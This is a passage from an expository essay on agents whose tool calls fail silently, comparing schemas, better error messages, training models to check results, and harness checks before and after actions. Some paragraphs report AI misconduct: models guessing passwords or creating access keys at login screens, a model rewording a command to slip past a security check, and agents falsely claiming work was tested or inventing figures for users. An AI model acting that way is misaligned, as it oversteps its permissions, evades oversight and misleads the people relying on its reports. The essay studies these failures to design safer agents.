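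They altered values in ways a language model plausibly would, such as writing `usa` for `us`, and scored 219 altered calls to 27 vendors. Excluding calls that the services understood anyway, 44 of the 61 calls whose constraint was stated only in prose failed silently, compared with none of the 111 whose constraint software could check.

The contrast reveals less about vendors than it appears to, because Monid checks every request against the schema before passing it on. This check produced 110 of the 111 errors, and those requests never reached a vendor. The first figure therefore mainly shows that a validator rejects what its schema forbids. The 44 of 61 is more informative, since it shows that when a bad value got past the validator, the vendor's server usually replied as though nothing was wrong. Putting rules in the schema is still good advice, but part of the benefit depends on having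 software that enforces them.

The validator's messages were also far better. All 113 of its rejections named the parameter and listed the legal values, so an agent can use them to correct its call. All 14 rejections from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which leaves the agent to guess what was wrong.

### Twelve models and a missing list

Listing a parameter's accepted values in the schema can also help before any validator is involved, because the model reads the schema when it writes the call. Li and colleagues gave twelve models tasks in everyday English, such as finding people who work in human resources, and sent the resulting calls to the live services. The description of the department parameter gave only one of its eighteen accepted terms, "executive", as an example, so the models had to guess the others. A search for `human_resources` returns nobody, because the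 vendor's term is `hr`. All 88 attempts failed. When the schema listed the accepted terms, none of 89 attempts failed, and the improvement was much the same for every model.

For two other parameters, the description already gave the values in a sentence, and the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. So the models needed to see the values, and a sentence listing all of them worked nearly as well as a schema. Not every undocumented parameter causes trouble, however. On another service, the language parameter listed no values, and every model used the standard codes, such as `en` for English.

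The 0 of 89 result measures only whether calls avoided a silent failure, not whether they answered the question. One task was to find engineers, but the seventeen department terms that Li and colleagues publish do not include engineering. A model that uses `it` instead gets plenty of rows and passes, but it has not searched for engineers. Li and colleagues observed this kind of substitution on a car-sales service whose description offered "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose `used` in 23 of 23 attempts, although the service also accepts `cpo`. Adding the full list of accepted values to the schema fixed the mistake in this case. The three-call comparison cannot detect such mistakes because it does not account for what the user wanted.

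Li and colleagues also ran the whole loop, including the answer to the user, 192 times. In 94 of these runs, the last search returned nothing even though many people matched what the agent was looking for. The agent tried another value in only 11 of those runs and never found the right one. Agents looking for information security staff tried `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec`, but the accepted value was `it`. One agent looking for engineers removed the filter and got 42,619,384 people of every profession.

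A separate model then classified the answers. In 41 percent of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28 percent it did so without any reservation. In 12 percent it invented a figure, in one case claiming that about 120,000 people work in human resources at American companies. Most answers included some caution, such as a note that the database might be incomplete. That is better than a flat denial, but it leaves the user to investigate with less information than the agent had.

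### Changing the tools and leaving the agent alone

Song, Su and colleagues tested the view more directly in *Aegis* (2025). They examined 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models from that year, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The tasks were to change airline bookings, handle retail orders, manage files, and work with customer and medical records. The researchers then changed the tools but not the models or their prompting.

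Two of the changes concern reporting. The command `cd` normally prints nothing, but the new version named the agent's current folder and listed its contents. With GPT-4.1, failures in which the agent had lost track of its folder fell from three to one in 30 file tasks. A tool like this would also expose the problem from the first section, where a restarted shell silently puts the agent back in a different folder.

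The medical tool returned only part of a patient's records by default. Agents often did not realise this and made decisions from an incomplete history. This was a common form of incomplete retrieval, which caused at least nine in ten medical failures for each model. Song and colleagues changed the tool to report how many records there were and how many it had returned. With GPT-4.1, failures of this type fell from ten to none in 30 tasks, but four tasks now failed because the agents fetched so much more data that they exceeded their token limit.

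Success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 percent, depending on the type of task, and the average cost of running each of the three models fell. Some of the gain isn't evidence for better reporting, because it came from tools that sorted results or calculated averages in advance, which saves the model work without revealing hidden failures. The gain was also smaller on tasks that Song and colleagues had not studied beforehand (7.0 percent against 11.8), and each benchmark had only 20 such tasks. Changes to the tools did little for agents that misread the user's instructions. In the file tasks with GPT-4.1, such failures fell from seven to six.

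### Where better reports run out

The person who runs an agent seldom controls its tools. A list of permitted values may take only one line of schema, but someone at each vendor has to write it and keep it current. An intermediary such as Monid can add the line if it knows the values, but Li and colleagues could find them only by trying one term after another. Intermediaries also miss some errors. When Li and colleagues sent five services a parameter missing from the schema, as an agent might by misspelling a name, one rejected it and four ignored it.

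SilentProbe also covered only requests that read data. Ignoring a filter on a search gives a wrong answer, but a service that ignored a filter on a deletion could remove every record it holds. The figure of 44 in 61 may not hold for writes, because vendors may well check those more strictly. The method of comparing three calls does not carry over to writes either, because a deletion, for example, would change the data that the next call works on.

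Schemas have a more basic limit because the vendor writes them before the call. A schema can specify that a folder name must not exceed 255 characters, but not that the user will still have disk quota when the call runs or that no other program will be holding the lock. Those conditions need to be checked at the moment of the action. HTTP provides a way to check some of them. A client can make a request conditional on, for example, a document still being the version the client last read, and the server answers 412 (Precondition Failed) if it is not. Nottingham and Fielding's standard includes a further code, 428, with which a server can refuse any request that lacks such a condition. These checks protect against another program's changes, but only where the service supports them and only for the conditions the caller thinks to attach.

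Even a prompt and accurate error message may be of little use to the agent that receives it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Of these, 949 included instructions on what to do next, and half of those instructions depended on something the server could not know about the caller, such as whether it had a terminal. Xu and Wu then tested five OpenAI models that could only call the tools of a simulated service. After an expired login, the models recovered in 82 percent of trials when the message gave only the cause. Adding an instruction to run a terminal command cut this to 45 percent. The recovery rate of GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in the GPT-6 generation, fell from 75 to 6 percent, although it had a login tool that would have solved the problem.

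When a call hit a rate limit, agents recovered in 6 percent of trials if the error message was "Wait before retrying." and in 88 percent if it also named the call to repeat. The bare message "Operation failed." led to recovery in a surprising 59 percent, but this was because the repeated call always succeeded immediately in the test, whereas a real service might have refused it again. These are mostly failures to recover, and an agent that stops and tells the user about a rate limit has not deceived anyone. Building on work that never happened is a larger problem, and agents can still do it after a clear error message, as the runs with visible permission errors in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues showed.

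Finally, a tool can truthfully report success and still leave the agent with a false belief. If `mkdir` created Gupta's folder in the root of the drive, as seems likely, it had no error to report. A message with the folder's full path would have helped, much as the improved `cd` does. The standard verbose option for `mkdir` on Linux would not have helped, because it only repeats the name as the caller typed it. Even when a tool states where it put a folder, the agent has to judge whether that is the right place, because only the agent has the user's request.

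## The view that models should learn to check results

An agent can find out that a folder has ended up in the wrong place by listing the desktop with a single command, even if the tool never reports the problem. Any current model can write that command when asked. The agent in Gupta's session listed the desktop only after it had moved his files. On this view, models already know how to check results, and developers can train them to do it habitually. A model with that habit would also check results when using services whose vendors never improve their error messages.

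*Before Agents Decide* (2026) calls such checks epistemic actions, a term it takes from Kirsh and Maglio, who in 1994 described actions that uncover information or make it easier to use. For example, turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see a hidden face doesn't bring the puzzle any closer to its solution, but it makes the next move easier to choose. The paper argues that designers rarely treat such preparation as a capability in its own right, and that an agent should judge whether its evidence is ready before it acts.

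### Why agents skip the check

There are four plausible explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A model can request several tool calls in one reply, or join several commands in one shell line. If it sends `mkdir archive` and `mv *.csv archive/` together, it has written the second command before seeing the result of the first. Batching avoids a separate model pass for each command, but it prevents the model from checking results between commands. It doesn't explain why an agent fails to check afterwards, or why some agents continue after receiving an error.

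**Scoring rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty.** Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which scores a software fix by whether it passes the project's tests. They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. An answer then scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

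This is an argument about answers, not an experiment with tools, and an agent can also check whether its commands succeeded. Suppose a command has a 2 percent chance of having failed silently, and that an undetected failure makes the final answer wrong. If the agent could repair the failure once it knew, checking would raise its expected score by 0.02 points even under right-or-wrong scoring. If it could not, for example because the user's disk quota has run out, right-or-wrong scoring would give it no reason to check, since an honest report of failure scores the same as a wrong answer. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so checking for a failure the agent can't repair would raise its expected score by 0.18 points.

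Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a related problem in training. Some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and the training rewarded runs in which the model guessed common passwords or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys. When Anthropic tested its production models on other tasks with a login screen, all of them tried to obtain credentials in every task. This suggests that rewards can teach an agent to push past a missing precondition instead of reporting it, although the login screen made the problem visible, so the model hadn't skipped a check. Anthropic removed about half of its computer-use training environments from future runs until it could improve them, so the card can't yet show whether the behavior stops once it is no longer rewarded.

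**Training examples contain few failures.** *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary open models with versions trained only on successful tool use. For Google's Gemma 3, this training raised task success from 24 to 57 percent, but recovery after a failed call only from 24 to 33 percent. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, recovery fell from 38 to 33 percent. Meta's Llama 3.1 is a counterexample, since its recovery rate rose from 22 to 49 percent without any failures to learn from. The explanation probably applies less to the largest current models, which also learn by trial and error in realistic environments, where some commands fail naturally.

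**Checks take time and extra steps.** The version of Gemma that Vuddanti and colleagues trained to recover from failures took about 3.2 steps per task, compared with 2.1 for the original. But that can't be the only reason models skip checks. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of 886 internal sessions that Anthropic reviewed, reports that Claude Mythos 5 skipped verification steps that would have taken almost no effort.

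### Judging an action and carrying it out

If models skipped checks because they did not know what an action required, they should also do badly when asked whether a described action is justified. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *From Evidence to Action*, using 656 cases from six fields, including customer service, engineering and healthcare.

In one example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before issuing it, the agent must find the right charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and establish that it qualifies for a refund. An automatic evaluator records what the agent has established about each object before each action. Reading the amount of one charge does not establish the amount of another, even if the two are equal. A refund that was allowed and went through still counts as a failure if the agent did not make these checks first.

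Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses. They ran every case three times with each of the ten combinations.

| Task | Cases | Success rates, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a proposed action on paper | 86 | 78 to 98 percent |
| Investigate, then rightly do nothing | 175 | 34 to 73 percent |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 31 to 61 percent |
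| Take several actions in a fixed chain | 132 | 12 to 65 percent |
| Take several actions with branching dependencies | 132 | 34 to 66 percent |

In the single-action cases, 37 to 67 percent of the runs that attempted an action did so before the investigation was complete. When agents finished investigating before they acted, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93 percent of the time. Some of that difference may be because the cases in which agents finish investigating are easier.

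The chained cases are the closest to `mkdir` followed by `mv`, because a later action may need a result from an earlier one. For example, a message to the customer might need the refund's reference number, or the agent might have to confirm that a record has changed. In 12 to 80 percent of runs in the fixed chains, the agent reached at least one action with a requirement unresolved. An action sent in a batch before the previous one had finished would count, but so would an ordinary missing look-up, so the figure does not measure how much harm batching does.

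The tasks on paper used different cases, which might have been easier, so Lin and colleagues gave 100 of the single-action cases to three combinations in both forms. On paper, with all the evidence supplied, the agents judged 95 to 99 percent of the cases correctly. When they had to find the evidence and act, they succeeded in 28 to 52 percent.

All 100 proposed actions were valid, so an agent that approved everything would have scored 100 percent on paper, but the agents rejected all 24 faulty proposals in a separate check. A further control used equal numbers of actions to allow, block and defer, and supplied the proposed action in both forms of the test. The gap shrank from 43 to 11 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 66 to 13 for GLM-5.2 in its own harness. It reversed for GLM-5.2 in the other harness, partly because many of its answers on paper were in an invalid format.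 This control scored only the decision, whereas the original test required every step to be right. Much of the original gap seems to come from having to work out the action, or from the stricter scoring. Still, agents that can usually recognise a justified action often act before they have justified one, so missing knowledge is not the whole cause.

A habit of looking may not be enough either, because an agent also needs to learn to stop when it does not find what it needs. In 43 cases, Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable. The three combinations they tested acted less often than before, but still went ahead in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that should have returned the missing record, although some of those calls may have come after the action. In another test, adding irrelevant records led agents to make about one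 more look-up per run but did not clearly change how often they acted.

A model also needs to avoid stopping too easily. When Lin and colleagues moved GLM-5.2 from its own harness to the shared one, failures from acting too early fell from 66 to 29 percent of single-action runs. But failures from never acting rose from 1 to 37 percent, so overall success hardly changed.

### Training on failed calls

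PALADIN tries to teach recovery directly. Vuddanti and colleagues took recordings of tool use and inserted failures such as timeouts, malformed replies and error codes. They cut each recording off at the failure and had GPT-5 write a sensible continuation. For example, the agent should stop after status 403 and report that it lacks permission. After status 500, a general server error, it should retry with increasingly long pauses and give up after three or four attempts.

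This produced more than 50,000 examples. A tag marked the start of each recovery, and the training gave extra weight to the text after it. The training minimised *L*₁ + λ*L*₂, where *L*₁ is the usual training error on successful examples, *L*₂ is the same measure restricted to the recovery text, and λ sets the weight. When an agent later ran into an error, PALADIN also looked up the most similar entry in a list of about 55 known failures and applied its remedy.

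With Gemma, recovery rose from 23.75 percent to 89.68 percent (the abstract gives 89.86). Vuddanti and colleagues also measured the trained models without the list:

| Model | Original recovery rate | After training, without the list | After training, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 percent | 61 percent | 90 percent |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 percent | 73 percent | 95 percent |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 50 percent | 81 percent | 96 percent |
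| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 percent | 49 percent | 80 percent |

Training on failures clearly helped three of the models, but Llama scored 49 percent without the list, no better than after training on successes alone. The list matters a great deal, and it is ordinary software rather than something the model has learned. In a comparison system, a copy of Gemma checked for errors after every call and could usually consult a set of prepared remedies. It scored 76 percent, more than the specially trained Gemma did without the list.

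The training also reduced false claims of success, from 71 percent of failures for the original Gemma to 17 percent for the trained version with the list. However, GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained models may have gained partly by matching its preferences. Vuddanti and colleagues also report good results on errors outside the list, but most of those figures are identical to the main results, so they add little evidence that the skill carries over.

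PALADIN mainly teaches an agent how to respond after an error appears. That would help with the visible permission errors that Kaynar and colleagues tested, but not when an agent receives half a sales table without a warning, because there would be no error to look up.

### What developers test

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, include some tests of missing tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes 500 prompts that ask the model to run code, read a file, use a shell or query a database when it has no tool to do so. The honest response is to say that the tool is missing. An answer counts as a hallucination if the model invents output and leads the user to believe it ran a tool. Anthropic built the set from prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had invented output, so that model does badly by design. The test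 detects agents that invent results, but not agents that receive an empty reply from a real tool and assume the command succeeded.

The same card describes lapses from Anthropic's internal use that more closely resemble a skipped check. In one, Claude reported that a production release was healthy without sufficiently verifying it. In another, it claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not.

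The later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. Anthropic also describes a case in which a faulty security check blocked all the model's version-control commands. The model rewrote one so that the check would not recognise it, but another safeguard stopped the command. Anthropic found workarounds of this kind in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored.

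OpenAI also tests for the opposite fault, asking for unnecessary confirmation. For its GPT-5.4 Thinking card, it repeated an earlier set of deception tests and added one for this behavior. An agent that asks the user before every step is tiresome, so training has to discourage needless questions without discouraging quick checks of the disk. In the introduction to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes that model as one that checks its work, but this is not a test result.

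### When no signal arrives

The main objection to this view is that a model can't learn to react to a signal it never receives. As Wang's argument implies, if `mkdir` returns the same text wherever it creates the folder, training can't teach the model to tell from that text where the folder is.

Proponents reply that the model can treat the command it is about to issue as a cue to check earlier results. It always has that command in view, so it doesn't have to wait for a signal from the tool. For example, an agent could learn to list the files in the backup before deleting the original photographs, however normal the copy looked.

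Checking every command this way would waste time, so the agent also has to learn when to check. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that a copy failed silently, in which case deleting the original would destroy eight hours of the user's work. The expected loss is about 29 seconds of work, and listing the backup takes a second or two, so the check is worthwhile. If the next command would stop with an error when the copy was missing, the agent can skip the check because little would be lost.

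Teaching models to check results would take different examples from PALADIN's. The training tasks would need tools that report success when nothing has happened, and a grader that inspects the files. A grader that reads only the agent's transcript could make the same mistake as the agent.

The check can also fail silently. When a `#` in the folder's path disabled the shell in Cursor, `ls` would return nothing and exit with status 0, like every other command. An empty listing after `mkdir` would expose the problem because the agent expected to see the new folder, but after a deletion it would look like confirmation. A safer check is one that should return something, such as listing a folder that still holds other files.

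Training a model to check results doesn't guarantee that it always will, as Gemma's remaining false claims of success show. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) argues that guidance alone cannot stop an agent from acting too early, and uses software outside the model to delay an action when required evidence is missing.

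## The view that surrounding software should do the checking

The harness runs every tool call, so a check in its code runs every time too. A well-trained model might list the backup before deleting the photographs in 98 sessions out of 100, but an `if` statement does it in all 100, however long the session has lasted and whichever model is in use. Such checks often take only milliseconds and need no model calls, and anyone can read the code to see why it blocked a command. A wrong check before an action usually sets the agent back one step, while having no check can lose the user's files.

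Checks before and after an action catch different failures. Before a move, the harness can detect that the destination already has a file of the same name and prevent an overwrite, but it can't predict that the disk will fill up halfway through. After the move, it can check exactly which files arrived, but it may be too late to recover the rest.

### Before: is the command well formed?

Althoubi wrote a program that checks three things before a shell command runs: whether the shell can parse it, whether the program it names is installed, and whether that program's help text lists the options used. He tested the checker on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a public collection of examples. The rest were commands he had damaged in one of four ways, with 1,986 of each kind: a made-up program name, broken syntax, a made-up long option or a made-up short option.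 The checker caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and flagged no valid ones.

That half follows from the test's design, because two of the four equal groups contained exactly the errors these two checks detect. The share in real use would depend on which mistakes agents make. Althoubi tried only 42 commands from a real model, all of them valid, so the study can't show how many real mistakes the checker would catch.

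All the false alarms involved genuine options that the checker did not find in the help text. When the checker ignored the most ambiguous kind of option, its false-alarm rate fell to 7.0 percent and it missed no further errors, but none of the made-up errors involved that kind of option.

The checker tests only whether a command is well formed. `mkdir /srv/archive` passes whether or not the agent has permission to write in `/srv`, and a copy passes even if the user has no disk quota left. Althoubi mentions that the checker could be extended to test whether a path exists and is writable. The shell already reports a missing program or broken syntax, and most programs reject an unknown option, so the checker mostly catches errors that would have been reported anyway.

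### Before: is the edit aimed at the right place?

Althoubi's tests of file edits deal directly with silent failures. He prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, determined the correct result of each in advance, and then changed the indentation or shifted the lines, as can happen after an agent reads a file but before it edits it.

| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly after the change | Applied wrongly with no error |
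|---|---|---|
| Exact text to replace | 17.6 percent | 0 |
| The same text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1 percent | 0 |
| Similar text | 97.7 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Line numbers | 0 | 99.1 percent |

After a shift of one line, line-numbered edits corrupted 99.1 percent of the files. Exact search-and-replace failed cleanly because each edit quotes the old text, which serves as a precondition. If the text is no longer there, the software rejects the edit and the agent can read the file again. The software must also reject the edit when the text occurs more than once. When Althoubi let the software use the first match instead, exact search-and-replace silently went wrong in 2.0 percent of trials.

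Making edits safer also means that fewer succeed. Althoubi's own editing program accepts an inexact match only if it is close and clearly better than the next-best match. The program made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51 percent of single edits to changed files, compared with 98 percent for loose matching.

A harness can also check whether the agent has seen the current version of a file. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) blocks edits to any file the agent has not read in the session. It also compares hashes, short codes computed from the file's contents, to detect changes made by another program.

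### Before: a rule that blocks writes

Some preconditions concern what the agent has already done. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 simulated requests from bank customers. An agent had to verify the customer's identity and log the verification before changing any data.

One version of their software divided the conversation into phases and was supposed to allow changes only after verification. But it had to infer the current phase, and when it inferred the wrong one, it let unauthorized changes through. Unauthorized changes occurred in 4.4 percent of tasks, compared with 4.3 percent without the software, and task success fell from 46 to 20 percent.

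The researchers then built PreconditionGateAgent, which dropped the phases and attached the rule to the tool calls. If the agent requested a change before a successful verification, the software intercepted the call and returned an instruction to verify first. None of the 467 writes went through before verification, and the agent completed 49 percent of the tasks. The average cost per task rose from 0.9 to 2.2 cents.

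The zero is expected because the gate intercepts every early write. The finding that task success did not fall is more informative, although this was an easy test. The unaided agent had broken the rule in only 4 of 93 tasks, so the gate probably had little to block. Lim and colleagues tested the gate on one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with one run per task and the necessary documents already in the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, which broke the rule in 42 percent of tasks under the same conditions, would have been a harder test. The harness can also check this precondition from its own records, which don't show whether a disk quota has been reached or another program holds a lock.

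Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote gates that read the current database before a change. Their GPT-4o mini agent handled airline bookings with tools that would, for example, cancel a ticket even when the airline's policy forbade it. In 78 percent of failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error. Adding four gates raised task success from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a larger repeat gave nearly the same gain.

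Almost all the gain came from the gate that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another gate was right only 5 percent of the time. In a retail test where the tools already enforced their own rules, the gates added little. Reddy and colleagues also chose to let a call through if a gate crashes, so even when ordinary code does the checking, some calls can go unchecked. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) instead recommends rejecting an action before it is sent if its authority is invalid.

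### After: accepting a result only if it passes

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a contract of the form {*P*} *t* {*Q*}, a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for reasoning about programs. *P* is the precondition of tool *t*, and *Q* is the postcondition. The software keeps a record, *S*, of facts it has accepted, and runs the tool only if *P* is true of *S*. When the tool returns a result, the software tests *Q* on *S* and the result together. If *Q* holds, the software adds the result to the record and shows it to the model. Otherwise it discards the result, leaves the record unchanged and tries another tool.

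In one ToolGate example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first service returns a temperature of 72 degrees and "sunny", but the postcondition also requires humidity, so ToolGate rejects the reply and calls a second service that supplies all three. The first reply would have answered the question, since the user had not asked about humidity.

On a set of realistic tasks that included managing code repositories and analyzing finances, the contracts rejected 29.4 percent of all tool calls. Empty replies made up 6.3 percentage points of that, including some with status 200. With GPT-5.2, average task success depended on which checks were on:

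| Checks in use | Average success |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and postconditions | 57.0 percent |
| Postconditions only | 52.5 percent |
| Preconditions only | 46.2 percent |
| Neither | 37.6 percent |

Postconditions contributed more, and the same was true with DeepSeek V3.2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their largely static tests may not capture rate limits, network delays or changing data, the conditions in which a result is most likely to be misleading.

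ToolGate's postcondition tests the tool's reply and the software's own record, not the disk or the remote database. If a file-writing tool returns "Created file" after storing only a proposal, a contract that checks for those words will accept the reply. Trying another tool after a rejection is safer for reads than for writes. Suppose a payment service charges a card but leaves a required field out of its reply. Rejecting the reply does not undo the charge, so a second payment tool could charge the customer again.

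### After: calls that half succeed

The wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues put around each tool reads the actual state instead. After an unclear reply such as a timeout, it waits briefly and runs a verifier, a read-only test of the intended effect. There are three possible answers:

- **True:** the effect is there, so the wrapper reports success and does not repeat the call.
- **False:** the effect is missing or incomplete, so the wrapper repeats the call with the same idempotency key, which lets the service recognize the repeat.
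- **Unknown:** the state is not clear yet, perhaps because the database is still showing an old value, so the wrapper waits and looks again, up to a fixed limit.

In one of Mansoor and colleagues' two test tasks, the agent records an invoice. If the service creates the row but fails before filling in the amount, a verifier that only checks for the row will pass it. They therefore test that the row exists and that the invoice number and amount are correct.

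Detecting a half-finished call is easier than finishing it. Repeating the call is safe if the service recognizes its idempotency key and resumes where it stopped. If the service ignores any call whose key it has seen before, the missing half stays missing. If it doesn't support keys, the repeat may duplicate the half that worked.

The algorithm as printed would also miss a half-finished call that returns a success code, because it runs the verifier only after an ambiguous reply and accepts any reply that reports success. To catch such calls, the wrapper would have to run the verifier after every write.

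They tested the wrapper in a simulator with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, using 25 runs for each setting. At the highest fault level, they set 35 percent of calls to time out after reaching the service and 15 percent to succeed only partly. When the task was to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message, the wrapper raised the success rate from 64 to 100 percent and cut the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72 to 20 percent. On the invoice task, the success rate was already 96 percent without the wrapper, but the share of runs with duplicates fell from 76 to 20 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because they prompted the unwrapped agent to retry without checking.

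A separate run at the medium fault level suggests that most of the benefit came from the check. Success was about 58 percent with blind retries, 80 percent when the software checked but never retried, and 72 percent when it checked and retried if necessary. The last two figures are too close to show that retrying lowered success.

Some recoveries do harm without repeating anything. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs of agents that write blocks of code, each of which can make several changes. They estimate that when a block failed after making some of its changes, the agent's recovery did harm 24.6 percent of the time. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect. The rest deleted user data or made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule that searches for repeated calls found 75 percent of the duplications but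 only 41 percent of all the harm, so a harness that relied on it would miss more than half.

### When the effect has not happened yet

A check after the action can be accurate and still come too early. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment, and broke individual writes in different ways. One of the systems tested was a guard that extends the wrapper from Mansoor and colleagues. It reads the state before repeating a write, allows for known delays, adds idempotency keys where the service accepts them, and blocks a repeat that it has no way to verify. Averaged over four models, these were the shares of runs with a duplicate:

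| What happened to the write | Agent alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| It worked, but the reply was lost | 9 percent | 0 |
| It worked, but the service reported an error | 21 percent | 0 |
| Half of a batch worked before a timeout | 25 percent | 0 |
| It timed out, then took effect 90 seconds later | 61 percent | 68 percent |
| The network delivered it twice | 74 percent | 74 percent |

The guard eliminated duplicates wherever reading the state could show what had happened, including after half-finished batches. It did not prevent duplicates when the original request was still in transit. In those cases the state check correctly found no effect, so the guard allowed the repeat, and then the original request arrived as well.

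Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless there is a known limit on the delay. If the original request never takes effect, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent can't distinguish it from one that never will, so it will resend that request too. Waiting two minutes before checking worked 99 percent of the time when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged up to two hours, even an hour's wait worked only 84 percent of the time.

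Without any guard, giving every service idempotency keys reduced duplicates from delayed requests to 9 percent. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt. The harness can attach the key for them, but the service still has to use it to recognize repeated requests.

### The folder and the spreadsheets

The tidying job from the first section needs two shell commands. With checks before and after, a harness could carry it out like this:

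```
source = "/home/ana/reports"
target = "/home/ana/archive"

# before
files = the .csv files in source, with a hash of each
stop if files is empty
stop if target exists and is not a folder

create target if it is missing
stop if target is not a folder

# move
for each file in files:
    move it into target, but never overwrite

# after
for each file in files:
    report it unless target has that name with the same hash
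    report it if it is still in source
```

Full paths prevent a restarted shell from creating the folder in the wrong place. The line after `mkdir` checks that command's postcondition and the move's precondition. In the Gemini CLI case, a similar line would have stopped the session before any file moved.

However, the harness would have to run this check with its own file functions. If it sent the check through cmd.exe with the same quotation marks, the garbled path would probably lead to the same folder in `C:\`, and the check would pass.

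The final loop is needed because, on Linux, some versions of `mv -n` return exit status 0 (success) even when they skip a file to avoid overwriting an existing one. The hash also catches an unrelated file that happens to have the same name.

### The gap between checking and acting

Suppose the harness finds no `budget.csv` in `archive`, and another program saves one there before the move runs. The check was correct when it ran, but an ordinary `mv` would now overwrite the new file. Disk space can also run out, or another process can take a lock, between the check and the command. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

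*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies the delay between an agent's check and the action that relies on it. The delay is long because the model has to read one result before it writes the next command. The study examined 66 tasks involving banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something that an earlier step had read and that could have changed in the meantime. This count doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

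Rewriting the user's request to encourage fresh checks reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. Combining the check and the action in one tool, so that the model no longer ran between them, cut the average gap between them in the Slack tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. That is a good argument for checking in the harness, although 0.07 seconds is still long enough for another program to save a file.

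To close the gap completely, the system that holds the data must check and act in a single operation. Linux has a rename option that fails if the new name is taken, which is the safest way to implement "never overwrite" in the pseudocode. `mkdir` already works this way, since it fails if the name is taken. For databases, *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) puts the validation in the same transaction as the change, so the database cancels the change if validation fails.

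For the same reason, the pseudocode has no separate test for permission or disk quota. The operating system tests permission and quota when it creates the folder and moves the files, and those results are more current than any the harness could get beforehand. A test before a long job is still useful because it can prevent an hour of copying onto a disk that was too small from the start.

### Who writes the conditions?

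Somebody has to write each condition, and the published examples show how easy it is to get one wrong. One ToolGate contract, for a video search, requires a list of results in which every video has a title and an address. An empty list meets that requirement because it has no videos to check, so the contract as printed would accept the kind of empty reply that Liu and colleagues want to catch. In the customer task from Mansoor and colleagues, the printed condition tests the customer's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages. That may be how the wrapped agent could succeed in every run and still duplicate something in a fifth of them.

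Mansoor and colleagues accept that software can't infer the full postcondition from a call alone, and that each new task therefore takes engineering work. Defenders of the view can reply that many conditions depend on the tool, not the task. A developer can write a check once that the target of a move is an existing folder, and that check will protect every user of the harness.

Software can also work out some preconditions by itself. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built *StateMirror*, a program that extracts a proposed action's preconditions and checks them against the actual files. For example, if a script imports a module, the program checks that the module exists. If it can't determine whether a precondition holds, it doesn't block the action. On 2,508 actions from coding agents, 94 percent of its warnings were correct, and its overall score implies that it caught about 72 percent of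 the faulty actions. A check typically took 1.5 milliseconds.

This works because the mistakes are repetitive. In 4,398 earlier runs, Shan and colleagues found 9,595 calls with a false assumption, and more than 85 percent of these concerned either files and folders or Python modules and names. They found the calls by searching for error messages, so the proportions may be different for silent failures. In a live test on 79 tasks, the warnings cut running time by 15.8 percent, but the agents solved about as many tasks as before.

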